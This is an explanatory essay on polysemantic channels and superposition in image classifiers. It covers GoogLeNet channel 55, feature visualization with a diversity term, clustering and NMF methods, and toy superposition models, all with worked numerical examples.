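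In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020, revised 2025), Dey, Taylor and colleagues tested one such method, principal component analysis, on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The first principal component of a layer is the direction along which its activations vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. There are as many components as neurons, but the first few may account for most of the variation.

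Researchers sampled activation vectors from ImageNet images before the nonlinearity, chose points along each component or neuron, and found the image patches whose activations were closest to each point. This gave a sequence of patches from one end of each direction to the other. Unlike maximising a dot product, selecting patches by distance penalises activity along other directions.

Dey and colleagues then showed 22 people two versions of each sequence, one in the right order and one shuffled, and asked which version changed coherently from left to right. Guessing would be right half the time. In every layer, people did better on average with principal components than with neurons. The gap was largest in the second convolutional layer and in the first two fully connected layers, fc1 and fc2, where every neuron receives input from the whole layer below.

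Two further measurements concern completeness, or how much of the layer's activity an explanation covers. In fc1, the first 42 principal components account for 80 per cent of the variance in the activations. Covering the same share with individual neurons takes the 2,782 highest-variance neurons, about two-thirds of the layer's 4,096. The researchers also removed directions one after another, highest variance first, and measured ImageNet accuracy. In most layers, removing principal components lowered accuracy more than removing neurons.

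Neurons can't do better than principal components in the variance comparison, because principal components are by definition the directions that capture the most variance. The size of the gap still shows that many neurons in fc1 must rise and fall together, so someone who studies them one at a time will see the same variation repeatedly. The removal test is more informative, since a high-variance direction could have mattered little for classification.

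It's harder to compare the user study with Network Dissection. Bau and colleagues rotated conv5, which is not among the layers where Dey and colleagues found the largest gaps, and they compared channels with random directions rather than fitted ones. "Interpretable" also has a different meaning in each study. A person can put a sequence in the right order even if they can't name what changes, or if several features change at once. The user study, with 22 participants, is also small compared with later tests in which people compared channels with learned directions.

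The earlier example with cat at (0.8, 0.6) and car at (0.6, 0.8) shows how a component can be complete and still mixed. Suppose the two features vary independently and by the same amount. With that amount as the unit, the matrix of variances and covariances is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.96\\0.96&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first principal component is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and it accounts for 98 per cent of the variance, against 50 per cent for either channel. It lies halfway between the cat and car directions, so it separates the two features less well than a single channel does. The second component, $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, equals 0.14 times the cat feature minus 0.14 times the car feature. No other rotation would isolate both features either, because a rotation keeps its axes at right angles. The directions that isolate them, (0.8, −0.6) for cat and (−0.6, 0.8) for car, are not at right angles.

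## One GoogLeNet channel that responds to cats, foxes and cars

The numbers for cat and car in these examples are invented, but channel 55 of mixed4e does respond to both. *Feature Visualization* describes it as responding to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. Just over two years later, Olah and colleagues listed cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The second list adds cat legs and omits foxes, so it isn't clear how many things excite this channel.

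An image optimised for the channel may show only one of the things the channel responds to, so it doesn't help to count them. Starting again from different noise may not help much either. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) cites an early experiment in which different random starts usually led to the same picture.

### Optimising several images to differ

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got the cats, foxes and cars by optimising several images together and rewarding them for being different. They took their measure of difference from work on artistic style transfer. For each image, the program computes a Gram matrix from a layer's activations:

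$$G_{i,j}=\sum_{x,y}h_{x,y,i}\,h_{x,y,j}.$$

An entry is large when channels $i$ and $j$ fire strongly at the same positions. The matrix sums over every position, so it records which channels fire together but not where. The optimiser therefore gains little by moving the same cat to another corner.

The diversity term compares the matrices of every pair of images. Write the matrix of image $a$ out as one long list of numbers, and rescale the list to a vector $u_a$ of length one. The term is then

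$$C=-\sum_{a\neq b}u_a\cdot u_b.$$

Each dot product is the cosine similarity of two images' lists. After a ReLU, it ranges from 0, for images that excite entirely different channels, to 1, for images whose matrices are the same up to scale. The optimiser maximises the images' activations plus $\lambda C$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight given to differences between the images.

Suppose we optimise two images, and that a cat excites the channel to 10 and a car excites it to 8 (both numbers are invented). The last three columns give the total score. The penalty is $2\lambda$ times the cosine because the sum counts each pair twice, once in each order.

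| Pair of images | Activation | Cosine | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same cat twice | 20 | 1.0 | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| a cat, and a cat with a stray eye in the background | 19.9 | 0.9 | 19.9 | 18.1 | 16.3 |
| a cat and a car | 18 | 0.2 | 18 | 17.6 | 17.2 |

Without the diversity term, the best result is two identical cats. At $\lambda=2$ the car appears, although it activates the channel less than a cat does. But at $\lambda=1$ the best result includes the stray eye, which slightly lowers the activation and appears only because it makes the images differ.

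*Feature Visualization* reports that pushing optimised images to differ from one another can introduce unrelated artefacts, such as eyes, and make the images differ in unnatural ways. This weakens the usual argument for optimised images, that everything in them is there because it excites the unit. One check is to read the channel's activation on each image separately. Another is to look at photographs from the dataset, which the article prints beside the optimised images.

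The term can also correct a misreading of an unmixed channel. The plain image for channel 143 of mixed4a has eyes and downward curves, so someone might think the channel detects the tops of dogs' heads. Some of the diverse images have no eyes, and one has upward curves, but they all show fur. The photographs are broadly consistent with this, and they include a spoon whose colour and texture are close enough to dog fur to activate the channel.

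### Balls, dog heads and cars

The diverse images for channel 9 of mixed5a also look quite unlike one another, but they all show balls, and most people would call the different kinds of ball facets of one feature. It's harder to say why cats and cars aren't facets of one feature too, since the evidence in both cases is a set of dissimilar pictures that excite one channel.

Olah and colleagues argue that channel 55 responds to cats and cars separately, not to something they have in common. The optimised images contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. The common feature might be two bright round things side by side, which both a face and a car front have, but whiskers and legs wouldn't help activate a detector for that. I'd consider this fairly strong evidence, but the diversity term could have added some of those details.

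The photographs carry some of the weight here, since nothing in them was put there to make a set more varied.

A better test is how the network builds and uses the unit. GoogLeNet has a channel that responds to dog heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues traced it back through the weights to two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other over three layers, and then a later channel takes input from both. The two views look different, but the network combines them in a detector for dog heads, so it makes sense to call them facets of one feature. The pictures alone don't show whether cats and foxes are two features or two facets of something like "furry face with pointed ears".

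The glossary of *Zoom In* doesn't help much in deciding whether a feature responds to one thing or several. It uses "multifaceted" for any feature that responds to several different cases, which makes polysemantic features a special case of multifaceted ones. It defines a pure feature as one that responds to a single latent variable, but we still have to decide what counts as a single variable.

### Starting from clusters of photographs

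Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune look for the different cases before they optimise anything. They worked on CaffeNet, and their method has six steps:

1. Collect images for the unit. For an output unit such as "bell pepper", these are the roughly 1,300 training images of that class. For a hidden unit, they are the 1,000 images or patches that excite it most, out of 50,000 validation images.
2. Record each image's activation vector in a late layer.
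3. Compress the vectors, first to 50 numbers with principal component analysis and then to two with t-SNE, a method that keeps similar items close together.
4. Group the resulting points into $k$ clusters, usually ten.
5. Average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster.
6. Optimise an image for the unit, starting from that blurry average instead of from noise.

For "bell pepper" this gave a single red pepper on a white background, groups of red peppers, yellow peppers, and green ones on the plant. For "grocery store" it gave rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and the shopfront seen from the car park. Output units are the easy case because, unlike hidden units, they have training labels that already group these pictures together.

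The starting image can change which local maximum the optimiser reaches, but not the objective, and sometimes it changes neither. When Nguyen and colleagues started from stuffed peppers, the optimiser still produced whole peppers. The failure was more serious in the fully connected layers. One unit in layer fc6 responds to turtles and scuba divers, but also to sharks, bells, human faces and trucks. From every starting image they show, including averages of faces and of vehicles, the optimiser produced much the same hybrid, a turtle with goggles.

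Nguyen and colleagues considered several explanations. The clusters may have been impure, the unit may be a true mixture, or it may detect something abstract, such as "something underwater" or a curved outline like that of goggles. Two methods for highlighting the responsible pixels didn't show which explanation was right. In convolutional layers, by contrast, the pictures stayed close to the photographs they started from. Channel 55 is in a convolutional layer, so the method might well separate the cats it responds to from the cars.

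Clustering wouldn't show how many features the channel has, though, because the researcher chooses the number of clusters, $k$. Ten clusters produced ten pictures of bell peppers, and two clusters for channel 55 might put the cats and foxes together. In *SPICE*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues also object that existing approaches to polysemantic units depend on a number of clusters set by hand.

### Matching clusters of patches

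*VITAL* also begins with real images, but it adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of a reference set, rather than maximising a unit. It sorts each channel's activations in the new image and in the references, then pulls the new image's highest value towards the references' average highest value, its second highest towards their average second highest, and so on. If a channel's activations are 1, 7 and 3, and the sorted reference values average 0, 2 and 4, the targets are 0, 4 and 2.

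For hidden units, the program also multiplies each activation by its relevance to the target unit. It calculates relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a unit's activation back through the network and divides it among the units that produced it. This weighting helps to exclude features such as grass, which may accompany a bird's beak in most photographs without contributing to a beak detector's activation.

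To separate the meanings of a mixed channel, the researchers grouped 1,000 patches with k-means clustering and used 50 reference patches for a visualisation. They show four channels of ResNet50, another ImageNet classifier:

| Channel | What the separate pictures show |
|---|---|
| 485 | burrito; dog body |
| 909 | mattress; race car |
| 1431 | abacus; bell pepper |
| 1524 | submarine; lotion; bulbul (a songbird) |

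These pairs are at least as odd as cats and cars, and they come from a different network, so channels like 55 aren't unique to GoogLeNet. But we can't tell from four selected examples how common such channels are.

The clustering separates the features here, before any optimisation starts. A picture built to match burrito patches will therefore look like a burrito, whatever in those patches excited the channel, although the relevance weighting should reduce this problem. The pictures do seem to excite their targets. Across 90 hidden units, the *VITAL* images scored 0.56 on a measure where 0.5 means they excite the unit about as well as its 50 strongest photographs. The older magnitude-constrained method scored 0.26. That test covered hidden units in general, not the separate pictures for mixed units.

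All of these methods give a researcher separate pictures but leave the channel mixed. For a new photograph, channel 55 still produces one number at each position, and the pictures of a cat, a fox and a car don't show which of them produced it. *PURE* (2024) and *Interpretability Without Tradeoffs* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) try to divide the unit itself.

### A car detector spread over dog detectors

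A circuit that Olah and colleagues found in GoogLeNet suggests that a network can mix two things in one channel even after learning to tell them apart. A channel in mixed4c detects cars by using channels from the layer below to detect windows at the top of its patch and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car feature over several channels that seem mainly to detect other things, especially dogs, rather than keeping a clean car detector.

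Olah and colleagues conclude that polysemantic channels are "in some sense, deliberate". Training has no intentions, so "deliberate" can only mean that the mixing wasn't a failure to separate cars from dogs, since the network had already separated them. The circuit supports this weaker claim. They suggest that the network saves channels by sharing them, which works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. One circuit can't establish this explanation, and small artificial networks are a better place to test it. They also don't say that channel 55, which is two layers above the clean car detector, belongs to this circuit.

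### Naming, crediting, removing and tracing

Treating a mixed channel as if it stood for one thing causes problems, and the simplest example is naming it. Suppose channel 55 marks 1,000 pixels in a labelled dataset, half on cats and half on cars, and cats cover 2,000 pixels in all. Its IoU for "cat" is then 500/2,500, or 0.2. This is five times the threshold of 0.04 used in Network Dissection, so the channel counts as a cat detector even though half of the pixels it marks are on cars. The label "cat, fox or car" is more accurate, but a researcher still can't tell from it which one is present when the channel responds.

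A wrong label makes explanations of the network's decisions misleading. Suppose channel 55 has an activation of 10 on a photograph of a sports car, and each unit of activation adds 0.3 to the "sports car" score. The explanation would correctly report that the channel contributed 3 to the score. But if the channel is labelled "cat", the explanation also suggests that the network recognises sports cars partly by detecting cats, and someone may start looking for cats in the training photographs.

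Real analyses depend on labels in this way. *VITAL* used LRP to find the three channels most relevant to a class and gave each a likely meaning. For "pineapple", it found channels for groups of fruit and interpreted them as a sign of overfitting. That conclusion holds only if those channels are responding to groups of fruit in pineapple photographs, so it could change if the channels have a second meaning.

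Removing a channel can also make a later layer respond to something that isn't in the picture. Suppose the first channel in the two-channel example stands in for channel 55, with cat at (0.8, 0.6) and car at (0.6, 0.8). A later layer can detect cars without interference from cats by using the weights (−0.6, 0.8). A car of strength 10 then gives a reading of 2.8, while a cat of strength 10 has the activations (8, 6) and gives a reading of 0. If a researcher sets the first channel to zero to test whether the network needs it for cats, the cat's activations become (0, 6) and the car reading rises to 4.8. That is higher than the 2.8 a real car of the same strength gave with both channels intact, even though the picture contains no car. If the network then misclassifies the photograph, the researcher can't tell how much of the error came from the lost cat signal and how much from the false car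 signal.

The same weights cause problems for anyone tracing a circuit. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) treats understanding neurons as a prerequisite for understanding the weights between them. In the example, the car detector has a weight of −0.6 from a channel that responds to cars. Read on its own, that weight seems to show that cars make the detector respond less, but it actually cancels the response to cats. The problem is worse when the channels at both ends are mixed. Olah and colleagues point out that a connection between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections that can't be considered individually.

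### Reading the channel in context

One could reply that the next layer receives all 832 channels of mixed4e, not channel 55 alone, and *Feature Visualization* says that neurons work in combination. If the channels for whiskers and ears are active at the same position, a researcher can conclude that channel 55 is responding to a cat there.

This should work for many photographs. In the two-channel example, a cat of strength 7.5 and a car of strength 10 both give a reading of 6 on the first channel, but we can tell them apart because the second channel reads 4.5 for the cat and 8 for the car. Since there are only two features, the two readings are also enough to calculate the strength of each.

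Identifying features from activations gets harder when there are more features than channels. If we add a dog feature at (0.71, 0.71), activations of about (7, 7) could come from a cat and a car at strength 5 each, or from one dog at strength 9.9. Someone who assumes that each patch contains only one feature will choose the dog, which is wrong if the patch shows a cat sitting on a car. The other channels that provide context may also be mixed, as the car circuit suggests, so they may need interpreting too.

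Context from the other channels' activations can correct the explanation of a single decision. It doesn't make removing a channel any safer, because the false car signal comes from the channels left in place. It doesn't help interpret a weight either, because a weight is the same for every photograph and so has no particular set of activations to go with it. To interpret the weight of −0.6, a researcher has to know the cat and car directions across both channels, which means interpreting a combination of channels instead of a single one.

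## A small network that stores more features than it has neurons

It's hard to test whether GoogLeNet mixes cars with dogs to save channels, because nobody has a complete list of the features it stores. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the features. The input to their network is a list of $n$ numbers, $x_1$ to $x_n$, each representing the strength of one feature. The network compresses the list into $m$ hidden numbers, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, then reconstructs the list as well as it can.

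Each feature is zero with probability $S$, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. At $S=0.9$ a feature is present in one input out of ten. Features in photographs are often sparse too, since most patches don't contain a dog's head. The invented features also differ in importance: an error on feature $i$ counts $I_i$ times in the quantity that training minimises,

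$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2,$$

where $x'$ is the reconstructed list. The network computes it in two steps:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\text{ReLU}(W^{T}h+b)=\text{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx+b).$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, so $h$ is again the sum $\sum_i x_iW_i$. The second step takes the dot product of $h$ with each feature direction, adds a bias $b$ and replaces negative results with zero.

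### Five features in two dimensions

With five features and two hidden numbers, each feature direction is an arrow in a plane. When the features were dense, training put the two most important ones at right angles and left out the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity the network stored four features as two pairs, with the arrows in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, and the arrows formed a pentagon.

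The matrix $W^TW$ shows what this costs. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product $W_i\cdot W_j$, which is how much feature $j$ at strength 1 adds to the reading of feature $i$. The diagonal entries show how strongly the network stores each feature, and the off-diagonal entries are the interference. In the dense case the matrix has a one on the diagonal for each of the two stored features and zeros elsewhere. For a regular pentagon with arrows of length one, it is

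$$W^{T}W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.31&-0.81&-0.81&0.31\\0.31&1&0.31&-0.81&-0.81\\-0.81&0.31&1&0.31&-0.81\\-0.81&-0.81&0.31&1&0.31\\0.31&-0.81&-0.81&0.31&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose only the first feature is present, at strength 1. The five readings are then the first column. ReLU correctly turns both −0.81s into zero, but the two readings of 0.31 remain, even though those features are absent. A negative bias can remove them. With a bias of −0.45 and arrows 1.2 times as long, the first feature still reads 1 and its neighbours read 0, but a feature at strength 0.5 now reads only 0.28. The trained networks had a milder form of this correction, with a slight negative bias and slightly longer arrows.

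No other arrangement of five arrows would have less total interference. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that for $d$ directions of length one in $m$ dimensions, the squares of the off-diagonal entries add up to at least $d(d-m)/m$. For five arrows in two dimensions, this minimum is 7.5, which the pentagon reaches exactly. But about 6.5 of the 7.5 comes from the negative entries, which ReLU removes whenever only one feature is present.

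The pentagon also depends on the features being equally common. When Elhage and colleagues made one of five equally important features about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution switched to two opposite pairs and dropped the rare feature.

### Why a linear network doesn't do this

Without the ReLU, the same network stores the $m$ most important features and ignores the others, however sparse they are. The reason is easiest to see with two features and one hidden number. Let each feature be present with probability $p$, independently of the other and always at strength 1. The network can store only the first feature, with $W=(1,0)$, or give the two features opposite signs, with $W=(1,-1)$. With equal importance and no bias, the squared errors are:

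| Network | Only one feature present | Both present | Average error | At $p=0.1$ | At $p=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stores the first feature only | 0 or 1 | 1 | $p$ | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| stores both, without ReLU | 1 | 2 | $2p$ | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| stores both, with ReLU | 0 | 2 | $2p^2$ | 0.02 | 0.72 |

Without ReLU, the first feature produces a reading of −1 for the second, and this error occurs every time a feature is present. With ReLU, errors occur only when both features are present, because they then cancel to $h=0$ and look like an empty input. These coincidences become rare much faster than the features themselves. Shi and colleagues show that even with the best linear decoder, the linear network can explain at most half the variance of each feature, however small $p$ is. That leaves the same total error as storing one feature and always guessing the average of the other.

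The same comparison works for larger networks. For a linear network, the interference part of the loss is roughly

$$\sum_{i\neq j}I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2,$$

so positive and negative overlaps are equally costly. With ReLU and a single feature at strength 1, it becomes

$$\sum_{i\neq j}I_j\,\text{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2,$$

and a negative overlap costs nothing.

Whether sharing is better depends on the features' importance as well as their sparsity. If an error on the second feature counts $I$ times as much as one on the first, with $I$ at most 1, sharing gives a loss of $p^2(1+I)$ and dropping the second feature gives a loss of $pI$. Sharing is therefore better when $p<I/(1+I)$. This threshold is 0.5 for equally important features and about 0.09 for $I=0.1$. Elhage and colleagues found similarly sharp boundaries when they trained networks at many combinations of sparsity and importance.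 *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) also found, in a different toy model, that the most important features get a dimension each, the least important get none, and those in between can share.

### Six features on four neurons

The hidden layer of the pentagon network has no ReLU, so its arrows can rotate freely and features have no reason to line up with individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a second version with ten features, five hidden neurons and a ReLU on the hidden layer. When each feature was present at least half the time, every neuron stored one feature. At intermediate sparsity, some neurons stored one feature and others stored several. When features were present at most 4 per cent of the time, each feature corresponded to a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

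A smaller code of the same kind, made up for illustration, shows what a researcher sees when trying to read such a layer. It has four neurons, which form six pairs, and each pair stores one feature. Feature 12 switches on neurons 1 and 2, feature 13 switches on neurons 1 and 3, and so on. The last three columns give the readings along three directions when each feature is present alone at strength 1.

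| Feature | Activations | Neuron 1 | Neurons 1 + 2 | Direction (1, 1, −1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 13 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 14 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 23 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 24 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 34 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Neuron 1 responds equally to three features, so it is polysemantic. Adding neuron 2 helps a little, since feature 12 now scores twice as much as any other. But an optimised image can contain several features. If the patch has room for all of them, adding features 13, 14, 23 and 24 to feature 12 raises the score from 2 to 6. Rewarding the angle by multiplying the score by the fourth power of the cosine doesn't prevent this, because the five-feature mixture still scores 2.9, compared with 2 for feature 12 alone.

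The direction (1, 1, −1, −1) isolates feature 12. Each of the four features that share one neuron with it contributes +1 and −1, which cancel, so drawing them doesn't raise the score. Feature 34 lowers the score, so the optimiser avoids drawing it. If features appeared one at a time, a later neuron with these weights and a ReLU would respond only to feature 12.

A researcher could also subtract 1 from the sum of neurons 1 and 2 and apply a ReLU. That removes the false readings from single features at full strength, but it also removes feature 12 when its strength is 0.5 or less, whereas the negative weights work at any strength.

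Reading the layer this way depends on few features being present at once. Features 12 and 34 together give the activations (1, 1, 1, 1), as do features 13 and 24, and features 14 and 23. No method that uses only the four neurons' activations can tell these three pairs apart, however complicated it is. The reading along (1, 1, −1, −1) is twice the strength of feature 12 minus twice the strength of feature 34, so it is zero when both are present at equal strength. Feature 34 spoils the reading of feature 12 in 1 per cent of cases if each feature is present independently in 1 per cent of patches, and in half of cases if each is present independently in half of patches.

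In this example, the right direction is easy to find because we know which neurons each feature uses. For a trained image network, researchers would have to learn the directions from data, which they try to do with sparse autoencoders.

### Mixed neurons without a shortage of neurons

Mixed neurons can occur without superposition, although superposition makes them unavoidable. The earlier cat and car example has two mixed neurons but only two features, so both features can always be recovered. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* warns that many researchers and grantmakers treat superposition and mixed neurons as the same thing.

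Chance can also produce mixed neurons. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) call this *incidental polysemanticity*. They argue that because a network's weights start out random, some neuron will happen to respond slightly more to a given feature than the others do, and training amplifies this advantage. If the same neuron has the advantage for two features, it may end up storing both, even if other neurons remain unused.

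*Incidental polysemanticity*, an earlier report on the work, shows this in a network much like the one Elhage and colleagues used, but with at least as many neurons as features. Training also penalises the total size of the hidden activations. The penalty shrinks every weight at the same rate, while the benefit of storing a feature makes each weight grow in proportion to its size. Large weights therefore grow and small ones vanish, until each feature uses one neuron. If two features have weights of the same sign on the same neuron, they interfere, and at least one of them stops using it. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU on the output removes the interference, so training does not separate the features.

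With $n$ features and $m$ neurons there are about $n^2/2$ pairs of features. Each pair has a $1/m$ chance of favouring the same neuron and a one-in-two chance of opposite signs, so we should expect about

$$\frac{n^2}{4m}$$

mixed neurons. For 256 features this predicts 64 mixed neurons out of 256, and still about 4 out of 4,096. The researchers trained networks across that range, and the counts followed the formula fairly closely. Adding neurons is therefore an expensive cure. A layer as wide as the number of features has room for every feature, but avoiding chance collisions takes a width close to the square of that number.

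One commenter objected that the training data never contains two features at once, and predicted that mixed neurons would become much rarer if it did. The researchers replied that unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that someone should measure the effect. The result is also harder to apply to GoogLeNet because each mixed neuron in the toy has a positive activation for one feature and a negative one for the other, while channel 55 of GoogLeNet's mixed4e has positive activations for both cats and cars. The report suggests that other neurons could supply the context to tell two such features apart, but the main experiment doesn't test that case.

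It also proposes undoing a chance collision by copying the mixed neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and continuing training. Each copy might then take over one feature. This would be a useful experiment on a channel like 55 because, if the network is short of channels, training might use the new one for something else instead of separating the mixed features.

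### Features that occur together

Correlation between features can also explain some mixed units. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on pairs of features that were always present or absent together. The networks put such features at right angles when there was room, and side by side when there wasn't. When space was tighter still, they merged features $a$ and $b$ into the single direction $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and lost the difference between them. In one experiment with three such pairs in two dimensions, all the pairs merged when features were present more than about 25 per cent of the time, and none merged when features were present less than about 5 per cent of the time.

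A unit that responds to both fur and ears could be a merger of this kind. Merging is a poor explanation for a unit that responds to both cats and cars, which seldom appear in the same image patch. When features never occurred together, the toy networks tended instead to represent them so that they interfered, in opposite directions where possible.

Overlap between correlated features can even be useful. If dog ears and dog snouts usually appear together, then when a snout raises the reading for ears, ears are usually there. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) found this effect in small networks that compressed lists of the words present in internet text. Features that occurred together formed clusters, and ReLU still helped to suppress false readings. The pentagon's evenly spaced arrows are therefore a guide to independent features, but may be a poor guide to the features of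 real photographs.

### Combining meanings and sharing neurons

A feature that switches on two neurons can look like an ordinary combination of two features. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) calls the first case *superposition* and the second *composition*, and illustrates them with coloured shapes, an example borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. With four colours and four shapes, one neuron for each coloured shape takes 16 neurons. Composition takes eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a green square switches on the "green" and "square" neurons, and each neuron has one meaning. Superposition can use just four on-off neurons, which have enough patterns to give each of the 16 coloured shapes its own, but then most of the neurons have no simple meaning.

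The black-and-white mosaic in *Feature Visualization* looks like composition because each channel makes sense alone. In the four-neuron code, a researcher who studied neurons 1 and 2 separately would find that each responds to three features, but would have no reason to guess that the two together represent the one feature they share.

Both strategies draw on the same limited set of patterns, so using more of one leaves less room for the other. Four on-off neurons have 16 patterns. Four features that combine freely use all of them, because they have 16 combinations. The same neurons can store 16 objects only if no two ever appear together. Sparse features lie between these extremes, since most of their combinations rarely occur, which leaves those patterns free for other uses. Thorpe also describes a code that mixes the strategies. For example, neurons A and B together mean green, and D and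 E together mean square. Colours share neurons with other colours, and shapes with other shapes, but any colour can still combine with any shape. To interpret this code, a researcher has to look for directions such as A + B before asking how the features combine.

### From toy networks to trained ones

The toy experiments show that training can produce superposition and that sparsity encourages it. Elhage and colleagues say it is ["very unclear what to generalize to real networks"], and some details seem specific to the toy models. For instance, in the version with a ReLU on the hidden layer, that ReLU doesn't help the network, and training shifts the neurons into the range where ReLU has no effect if the design allows it.

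Nobody can write down $W^TW$ for GoogLeNet because its feature directions are unknown. Shi and colleagues point out that finding mixed neurons in a trained network isn't enough to establish superposition, since rotation or chance could have produced them. It would be stronger evidence if a decoder could recover the strengths of more features than the layer has dimensions from the layer's activations. Counting features this way still assumes that each feature has one direction. Shi and colleagues cite studies of trained language models in which some quantities follow a curve through activation space and some concepts take up several dimensions.

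GoogLeNet's car circuit first separates cars from dogs and then mixes them, which fits superposition better than pure accident. Retraining the network from several random starts would be a stronger test. If mixing is mostly accidental, the features that share a channel should change from one trained copy to the next. If the network has too few channels for its features, features that rarely occur together should share channels more often than chance predicts in every copy.

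## Choosing combinations of channels from the network's own activations

Picking pairs of channels by hand or weighting channels at random leaves out how strongly each channel fires on real photographs, which is easy to measure. If certain channels tend to fire together, their combination is a natural one to draw. The activation vector at each position is already such a combination, but one photograph produces a vector for every position, and a dataset produces many millions. Researchers need to summarise the vectors before drawing anything, and the summary can mix features or separate them.

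### Factoring one photograph into groups

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* flattens a layer's block of activations into a table with a row for each position and a column for each channel. In mixed4d, one photograph gives a table of 196 rows and 528 columns. The next step is to approximate this table $A$ as the product of two much smaller ones:

$$A\approx HW.$$

Each row of $W$ is a *group*, a list of weights with one entry per channel. Each column of $H$ gives the strength of one group at every position. The researcher chooses the number of groups, and an algorithm searches for the entries of $H$ and $W$ that minimise the total squared difference between $A$ and $HW$. In non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), no entry of $H$ or $W$ can be negative.

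Take an invented photograph with four positions and three channels, where the first two positions show fur and the last two show grass:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&2&0\\4&4&0\\0&1&3\\0&2&6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\4&0\\0&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The fur group is (1, 1, 0) and the grass group is (0, 1, 3), so channel 2 belongs to both. Its activation is 2 at both the first and last positions, and the factorisation attributes the first to fur and the last to grass. Someone who looked at channel 2 alone couldn't tell the two activations apart.

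The researcher then optimises one image for each group and uses the matching column of $H$ as a map of where the group is active, which leaves a few images and maps to examine instead of hundreds of channels.

The pictures may mix features more than the maps do. At the third position the fur group has a strength of 0 in $H$, but the dot product of (0, 1, 3) with (1, 1, 0) is 1, because grass also excites channel 2. An optimiser that maximises the plain dot product can raise the fur score by adding grass. Adding grass helps less if the score also rewards a close match in angle.

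### What the non-negativity does

Without the constraint, two other groups reproduce the same table exactly:

$$(0.31,\;0.57,\;0.76)\quad\text{and}\quad(0.65,\;0.45,\;-0.61).$$

Principal component analysis finds these directions if it doesn't subtract the average first. Each direction combines fur and grass. To reproduce the first position, which contains only fur, we have to add 1.76 times the first direction to 2.21 times the second. Channel 3 then receives +1.34 from one and −1.34 from the other, and these cancel.

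Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, give this cancellation as the reason principal components are hard to interpret. With NMF, nothing can cancel, so a group can contribute to a position only if its channels fire there. The non-negativity constraint also suits activations after a ReLU, which are never negative. It makes the groups less efficient at representing the activations, but Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues accepted this because the groups seemed more independent and meaningful in their experience, though they don't report a measurement.

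Non-negativity doesn't guarantee the right groups. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) points out that a factorisation of this kind is generally not unique. In the earlier example, with cat at (0.8, 0.6) and car at (0.6, 0.8), those two directions reproduce every mixture of cats and cars. But (1, 0) and (0, 1) are also non-negative and reproduce the same mixtures, so an algorithm could return these instead, and they are just the two mixed channels. The fur and grass example has a unique answer (apart from scaling and order) only because channel 1 fires for fur alone and channel 3 for grass alone.

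### Why the groups belong to one photograph

The algorithm fits its groups to the patches in one photograph. Suppose another photograph contains a patch with the activations (3, 0, 0). The best approximation using the fur and grass groups is (1.5, 1.5, 0), which leaves half of the squared activation unexplained. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* therefore calculates new groups for every image, so the "fur" groups in two photographs may weight the channels differently.

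Applying NMF to one photograph at a time helps when a layer stores more features than it has channels. In the code that stores six features on four neurons, covering every feature would take six groups, but NMF normally uses far fewer groups than there are neurons. A photograph that contains only features 12 and 13, in separate patches, has two kinds of activation vector, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0). NMF with two groups recovers both exactly, even though the features share neuron 1.

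But if these two features always appeared together in the same proportion, NMF could reproduce the table with only one group, (2, 1, 1, 0). The network would still store two features, and the group would mix them only because of how they appear in the photograph.

The number of groups has a similar effect. Collins and colleagues stacked the positions from several photographs into one table, using activations from the deepest convolutional layer of VGG-19, another ImageNet classifier. When they used one group on photographs of a gymnast, it covered most of her body. Using two groups separated her midsection from her limbs, using three separated her arms from her legs, and adding a fourth picked out the beam. The activations were the same each time, so finding arms and legs in the same group doesn't mean that the network fails to distinguish them.

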